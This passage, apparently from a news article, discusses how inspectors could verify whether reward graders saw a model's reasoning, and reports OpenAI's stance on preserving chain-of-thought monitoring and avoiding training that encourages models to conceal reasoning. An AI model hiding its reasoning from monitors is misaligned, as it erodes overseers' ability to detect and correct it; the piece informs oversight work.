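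To check such a claim, an inspector would need the code that computes rewards, a record of what text each grader received, and some assurance that these records cover every training run that shaped the final weights. The inspector could then check directly whether a grader received the reasoning, instead of inferring it from the model's behavior. Even complete records would not show how much rewards for the answers had changed the reasoning.

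OpenAI says it won't accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior extends to unfamiliar situations. It has promised more details of its approach. Tomek Korbak, who works on the problem at OpenAI, wrote on X that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. The company is looking into monitoring models' activations and into training that would make reasoning more informative without encouraging concealment.
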